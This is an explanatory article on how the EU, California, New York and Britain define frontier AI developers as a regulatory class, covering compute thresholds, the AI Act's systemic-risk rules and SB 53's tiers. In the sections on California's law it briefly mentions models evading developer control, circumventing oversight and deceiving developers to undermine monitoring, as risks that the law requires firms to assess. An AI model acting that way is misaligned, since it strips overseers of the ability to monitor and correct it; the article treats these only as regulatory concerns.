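# Frontier AI developers as a separate regulatory class in the EU, the US and the UK

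## Frontier developers, training compute and the first attempts to draw a line

A frontier AI developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Since 2023, legislators in the European Union and several US states have placed duties on these companies that most AI firms do not have, such as publishing a safety plan, assessing models for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Britain has proposals but no such law. A group of firms that a law singles out in this way is a regulatory class, and legislators who create one must define which firms it covers.

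People use the word "frontier" in two senses, which the policy researchers Toner and Fist distinguished after a series of workshops in the summer of 2023. In the first sense, a frontier model is one at or beyond the current cutting edge, so it stops being one when the field overtakes it. In the second, it is any model above a certain level of risk, however old it is. Toner and Fist thought the first sense more workable for regulation. Most legislators have since chosen a fixed numerical limit, which works more like the second sense because a model that has passed the limit never drops back below it.

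### What a developer does

Modern models are trained in two stages, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes for Meta's own models. A model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions, suit human preferences and improve at specific tasks such as writing code. Developers add most safety measures at this stage.

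The developer then decides who gets access to the model. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access through a chatbot or a programming interface. It can publish the parameters for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weight model, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It can also use the model internally, whether or not it releases it, as Meta did when it used its largest Llama model to improve the smaller ones.

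Deploying an AI system is different from developing a model. A hospital that buys access to a model and builds an appointment assistant on it has deployed a system without training anything. The hospital knows its patients and its setting, but it has little control over what the model can do or the safeguards that the developer trained into it. Many companies do both, and some fall in between because they fine-tune another company's model, which means training it further on their own data. With enough additional training, it becomes hard to say whose model it is.

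### Three ways to trigger a duty

The oldest approach is use-based regulation, which sets rules according to what an AI system is for, regardless of who built it or how large the model is. Colorado's 2024 bill took this approach. The law firm Foley (2024) said the bill regulated AI by business sector or application, and contrasted it with a Californian proposal from the same year.

A model-based trigger depends on a property of the model. The standard example is the reporting rule that President Biden issued in October 2023, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a quantity explained below. An entity-based trigger depends on a property of the company, and the usual example is revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how California's current law combines a test of $500 million in annual revenue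 with a model-based test. A Michigan bill uses the amount the developer has spent on computing over the previous twelve months.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), made the fullest early case for going beyond use-based rules. Its contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They accepted that sector rules were valuable but expected them to miss some of the gravest risks.

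The first is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance jumped once training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 operations. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. Anderljung and colleagues answered that all-or-nothing scoring is right for many purposes, since what matters about a sum is whether the answer is correct.

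The second reason is that safeguards on a released model can fail, because users keep finding ways to bypass them. The third is that models spread. When Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the parameters on public websites within a week. A regulator that oversees hospitals and power stations has no power over a criminal who has downloaded a copy. If the argument is right, some duties have to apply to the developer before release.

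That last step depends on an assumption, which the white paper states openly, that highly capable models will continue to need resources only a handful of organisations have. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that if millions of people could build such models, regulating use and defending against misuse might deserve more of the effort.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed.

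For a language model, one multiplication gives a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

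Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 family, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The formula also works for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 3.15 × 10^23, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

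A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, or the law presumes that they do. The EU's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, and Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 times that amount. The main American threshold is 10^26, of which the same model reaches only 38%. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross it. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so the tenfold gap between the two thresholds represents about twenty months of growth.

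Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters to process a given token. Estimates of training compute usually count only these active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, therefore goes into the formula as 50 billion.

Proposals also differ on which training to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total when they wrote, and downstream firms often repeat it many times on the same model, which makes a running total impractical. A recital to the EU's AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Neither approach counts inference, the computing a finished model uses to answer its users, although for a popular model inference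 can add up to far more than training.

### Why legislators chose compute

A rule that applies before a model is trained or released needs a measure that is available by then. Training compute can be forecast before training begins, whereas test scores require a trained model and user counts require a released one. Large training runs are too expensive to improvise, so developers choose the number of parameters and training tokens in advance, and compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two. Anderljung and colleagues held that any legal definition must let a company work out, before building a model, whether the rules will apply to it.

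There is also an empirical reason to use training compute. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models that make fewer errors also tend to be better at practical tasks, though this ability improves much less smoothly. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups without a written exemption. Outsiders can also check compute, because a cloud provider knows roughly how much a customer has bought without seeing the customer's data or code.

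Heim and Koessler defended training compute as an imperfect proxy for danger. They proposed using it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, which should then determine the precautions a developer must take. Compute also becomes a less reliable indicator as better algorithms get more ability from each operation, a weakness already noted in the 2023 white paper. Participants in Toner and Fist's workshops considered the alternatives (benchmark scores, energy use and how widely people rely on a model) but found none sufficient on its own.

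### The first lines, 2023–2024

In an appendix to the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues had offered 10^26 operations as one simple option for a threshold, but said they had no definite recommendation. They noted that a training run of that size would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone, and suggested that the threshold might fall automatically as algorithms improved.

Within four months, the same threshold of 10^26 operations became official policy. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), directed the Commerce Secretary to collect reports from companies that were developing powerful "dual-use" models or showed an intention to. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's parameters and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out harmful behaviour.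 For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Secretary defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the order required to be updated regularly.

The order required disclosure but did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). CSIS found in 2026 that the order's 10^26 threshold was still the reference point for most state bills. A voluntary federal category returned that year, when Trump's Order 14409 created a group of "covered frontier models" for early government oversight without licensing (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

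Meanwhile, the British and South Korean governments had tried an approach without a numerical threshold. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The companies listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

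*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This is Toner and Fist's first sense, and it never goes out of date, but it is loose enough that two companies could disagree about whether a given model qualifies. That hardly matters when the commitments apply only to companies that sign them, but it would matter a great deal in a statute with penalties.

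California's legislature tried to write such a statute with Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Under the full text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

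The bill would have required much more than reporting. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before using the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, even internally, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", which included mass casualties and cyberattacks on infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have used or released the model. Developers would also have needed an outside audit every year from 2026.

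Under the double test, a state agency could change the required number of operations from 2027, but the $100 million threshold stayed in the statute and rose with inflation, while the price of computing was falling. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not have brought in any model that cost less than $100 million to train.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 despite opposition from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he wrote could give the public a false sense of security,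 since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even basic functions when a large model performed them.

These complaints imply opposite changes to the bill. The first implies that it covered too little and should have included dangerous small models, as Biden's lower limit for biological models already did in part. The second implies that it covered too much and that regulation should depend on how a model is used, which brings back the problem that nobody can list a general-purpose model's uses in advance. Newsom also asked for rules based on firmer evidence about where AI was heading, and commissioned an expert report. A year after the veto, he signed a lighter law, also by Wiener, that kept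 the 10^26 threshold.

Newsom's message combined two questions that are better considered separately: whether the law should treat frontier developers as a separate class at all and, if so, which developers belong in it.

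## The EU: providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, mostly regulates AI according to how it is used. According to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, the law bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. One chapter instead places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, whatever people use the models for, and heavier duties on companies whose models have "systemic risk". The companies with the heavier duties are the EU's equivalent of a class of frontier developers.

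A company enters the class because of a model it provides, regardless of its revenue, staff numbers or research budget. Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the Act. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

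### General-purpose models and their providers

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different products. The definition sets no numerical threshold. The Commission thought it impractical to list the tasks a model must be able to do, so it chose an indicative test: the developer used more than 10^23 operations to train the model, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

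That amount of compute is meant to represent a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, the kind of model that a recital to the Act treats as general-purpose. By the 6 × N × D formula, a model of that size reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. GPT-3, from 2020, would pass the test with about three times the required compute. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* by the law firm Bird & Bird. It raised the figure because its examples of models below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

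The test can misclassify a model in either direction, and the definition then prevails. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations passes the test, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcribing speech is all it can do well. An unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations fails the test but is still a general-purpose model.

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or for free. The company can be based anywhere. Offering the model through a programming interface, as a download or in a chatbot counts as placing it on the market. A foreign developer can stay outside the law by clearly ruling out the distribution and use of its model in the EU. If a customer then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the customer becomes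 the provider.

The European Commission also treats a model as being on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A recital exempts other purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk. It is unclear how far the rules cover internal use, because Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company could argue that a powerful model it keeps for its own researchers is not yet covered.

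### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of a model's reach or its foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

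This wording is nearly the same as in the voluntary commitments that companies accepted at Seoul, but here it is part of a statute with penalties. The Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve.

A developer planning a training run cannot be certain whether the resulting model will match the best models of its day, so the Act also sets a compute threshold. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but the use of this power is disputed.

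The definition is relative to the most advanced models, but the compute threshold is fixed at 10^25 floating-point operations. As training runs grow, more models will exceed the threshold without being close to the most advanced. Unless the Commission changes it, their providers can escape the classification only by contesting it for each model.

### What counts towards the total

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. The Commission considers a model to begin with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities and to include all later development by the provider, before or after release. If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and uses another 2 × 10^24 in later training, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. Heim and Koessler's narrower count would have excluded that model.

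The Commission chose this broad view because developers now make models from other models, which blurs the boundaries between them. They distil a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, merge the parameters of several models, or store parameters less precisely so that the model costs less to run. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that a smaller or more efficient version of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did.

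An annex to the guidelines describes two ways to estimate compute. A provider can calculate it from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast, or from the model's architecture, as in the 6 × N × D formula.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Because companies allocate computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. A company whose estimate is lower has to keep checking, since later training may push the model past the threshold. The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the company calculated it.

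The provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, perhaps because it was trained inefficiently or its compute went into a narrow set of skills. The provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or, for a model still in training, forecasts of them. The European Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP presumably has an easier case than one whose model used 10^26. Before it rejects an argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

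A provider cannot avoid the duty to reduce systemic risk by arguing that its safeguards have removed the risk. In the Commission's view, a model that refuses to help build a weapon because of its safety training still presents the systemic risk that the training is meant to control. The provider can count its safeguards towards meeting the duty. The Commission's view seems right for safeguards that users can bypass or, with an open-weight model, remove.

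The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the provider contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the provider's case, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still reclassify the model by another route.

The EU threshold therefore does more than the first filter that Heim and Koessler proposed. A developer whose model crosses it takes on the duties at once and has to argue that they should not apply. Several of the duties consist of examining the model, which narrows the practical difference.

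### Designation below the threshold

The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model of any size as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This addresses Newsom's objection to the Californian bill, that a smaller model might be just as dangerous as a large one. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent members according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risks through its reach or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through long tasks.

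Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider. Most of the criteria concern the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and test results, including how autonomously it can act and what tools it can use. The other two are its number of registered end-users and its impact on the EU market, which the law presumes is high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model.

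Ten thousand businesses is not many for a popular product, and a provider could reach that number with a model well behind the frontier. The presumption covers only the model's reach, so the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria and decide whether to designate it as having systemic risk.

Whether reach belongs in the test is debatable. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that it does in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, because some harms arise only when many people use the same model. A slight political slant in one chatbot may hardly affect a single user, but it could shift public opinion across millions of conversations. These harms do not require a very capable model. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think its harms are almost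 certainly happening already, whereas there is no consensus on how likely or severe the catastrophic risks are. They propose that providers above certain thresholds report their monthly users to the regulator.

Article 3(65) of the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, but a recital treats a significant market impact due to reach as enough by itself. If the Commission relied heavily on reach, the class would include widely used models as well as the most capable ones, and the case for regulating it separately would have to cover political bias and misinformation as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

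A designated provider takes on the duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations but that its provider did not report. In that case the duties apply from the date the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to report it.

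Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one or announced any designation. Outsiders therefore have to work out which developers are in the class from estimates of training compute, which many developers do not disclose.

### Companies that modify another company's model

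Many firms fine-tune models they did not build, and the Act does not specify when such a firm becomes a provider itself. The European Commission considers the firm the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

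For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. To meet the criterion, a firm would have to use more compute on the modification than the EU's threshold for an entire frontier model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, about 1% of the original compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications meet the criterion now and calls it forward-looking.

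If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the amount that would apply to Llama 3.1 405B. A developer that publishes its training compute therefore lets firms that build on its model use more compute before they reach the limit.

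The Commission chose a relative limit because further training on the same data takes more operations in a larger model. California's SB 1047 had used fixed amounts. For a small model, the European limit is much stricter in absolute terms, but a firm that exceeds it is also much less likely to face heavy duties. If the original model has no systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. If it does, the law presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, and the firm must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of the upper tier.

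### The basic duties and the added ones

Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties under Article 53, mainly to provide information. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires technical documents for the authorities, a guide for companies that build products on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the risk-management duties that Article 55 adds for models with systemic risk. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Article 53 duties, unless their models have systemic risk.

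| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for non-EU providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
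| Notifying the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluations, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters, license the model so that anyone can use, change and redistribute it, and not make money from access to it. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, but the Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions on dangerous uses.

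The AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously for as long as the model exists, not only before release. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require that, before training a model, a developer have the ability to shut it down completely.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves many details open, including how thoroughly a company must test its model. These are covered in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the small number whose models have systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

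Under the safety chapter, a company writes a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it will identify systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable and keep them under control. The Commission lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must also decide who within it is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. People in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work.

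Companies that sign the Code can demonstrate compliance by following it. Non-signatories have the same legal duties but must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, the journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

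The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and is not on the list. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, are not on it either.

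The list of signatories is a poor substitute for the missing list of models. It includes companies such as Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, and the European Commission's rules let a firm sign the safety chapter even if it has no systemic-risk model. A company can also belong to the class without signing.

### The 2026 amendment and the start of enforcement

In July 2026 the EU adopted its first substantive amendment to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as it is known, mainly concerns the part of the Act that regulates AI by use. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028.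 The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sole supervision of certain products built on those models.

The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates. The Commission marks every change from the amendment in its online text of the Act, and there are none in Articles 51, 52 and 53. The threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations, and the procedure for entering and leaving the class is the same as in 2024. So the EU has postponed much of its use-based regulation, but not its rules for the most advanced models.

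Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit is higher for providers with turnover above €500 million. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

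The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, as it did with providers during the first year, and to use its formal powers if those fail. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first covered security, independent evaluations and post-release monitoring. The Commission has not named the companies that received it, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in the informal discussions. Publishing a summary is one of the basic duties, so a company could receive that request even if all its models were far below the 10^25 threshold.

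## The US: frontier developers and large frontier developers

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI developers, but California, New York and Illinois have. The three state laws use nearly identical definitions, which California's legislature wrote first. Unlike the EU's rules, their requirements depend on the company as well as the model. Training compute determines whether a developer belongs to the class, and revenue determines how heavy its duties are.

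### California's two tiers

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. "Foundation model" means much the same as the EU's "general-purpose model". A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much compute. A company therefore joins the class when it starts a large enough training run, whatever its revenue and whether or not it releases the model.

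The count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the model would have needed another 6.2 × 10^25 to become a frontier model. A model that starts closer to the threshold could easily cross it through later training, a possibility raised in the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

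Cooley also advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them. It probably doesn't cover most of them. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a company must itself use more than 10^26 operations, not counting those used by the original developer. The EU's threshold for such companies is a third of the original model's compute. California's threshold is higher than the EU's if the original model took less than 3 × 10^26 operations, and lower if it took more.

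A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could be a large frontier developer. An independent start-up with an equally capable model might not be, even if it had raised billions of dollars, because investment does not count as revenue. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027.

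Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
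- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The EU's "systemic risk" is much broader. A popular chatbot that gradually shifted public opinion might present a systemic risk in the EU, but that alone would not make it a catastrophic risk in California.

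SB 53 divides the duties between the tiers as follows.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
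| Protect safety staff who report dangers or violations | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments on release | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

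The basic facts are the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Most companies would publish these anyway to attract customers.

The frontier AI framework is a much larger task. A large developer must describe how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased parameters from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. But the state sets no standard for the contents. It can penalize a developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company that promises less has less to violate. This is considerably weaker than SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk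 of critical harm.

SB 53 deals with internal use more clearly than the EU's AI Act. A developer does not have to publish a report on a model that it has not made available to anyone else. A large developer's framework must still cover the risks of using such a model internally, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

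A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's parameters counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to tell the state about a theft that had not yet harmed anyone.

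SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can bring a case under it. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. Its safety staff can still sue if it retaliates against them. Otherwise, the rules for smaller developers depend largely on voluntary compliance.

### How SB 53 changed in the legislature

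The bill was stricter before its final amendments. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold for the upper tier from $100 million to $500 million, which spared frontier developers with revenue between those figures the heavier duties. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which explains the gap for stolen parameters.

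Anthropic and a coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry associations, opposed it. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further, although the committee noted that some organisations might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

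The legislature wrote its reasons for a narrow class into the law. It wanted to address the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It left those companies out for the present, but accepted part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047 by acknowledging that their models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation might then be necessary.

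### New York: from compute cost to revenue

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally used a different definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had a single tier. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, based on average US cloud prices when training began. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. All the duties fell on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models.

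The rule on distilled models would have covered fewer companies than it seems to. A company that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have had its own frontier model, but no duties until it had made about seventeen such models. The rule would mainly have affected established developers, who would have had the same duties for their smaller distilled models as for their largest models.

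When Hochul signed the first version, legislators had already agreed to replace its compute-cost thresholds with a $500 million revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). After the amendments passed, Cooley reported that they had removed the $100 million cost floor and the rule on distilled models. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* confirms this. It repeals the original article and substitutes definitions that closely follow California's. A frontier model is now any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost, and the law no longer mentions distillation. A distilled model therefore seems to count only if its own training passes the threshold.

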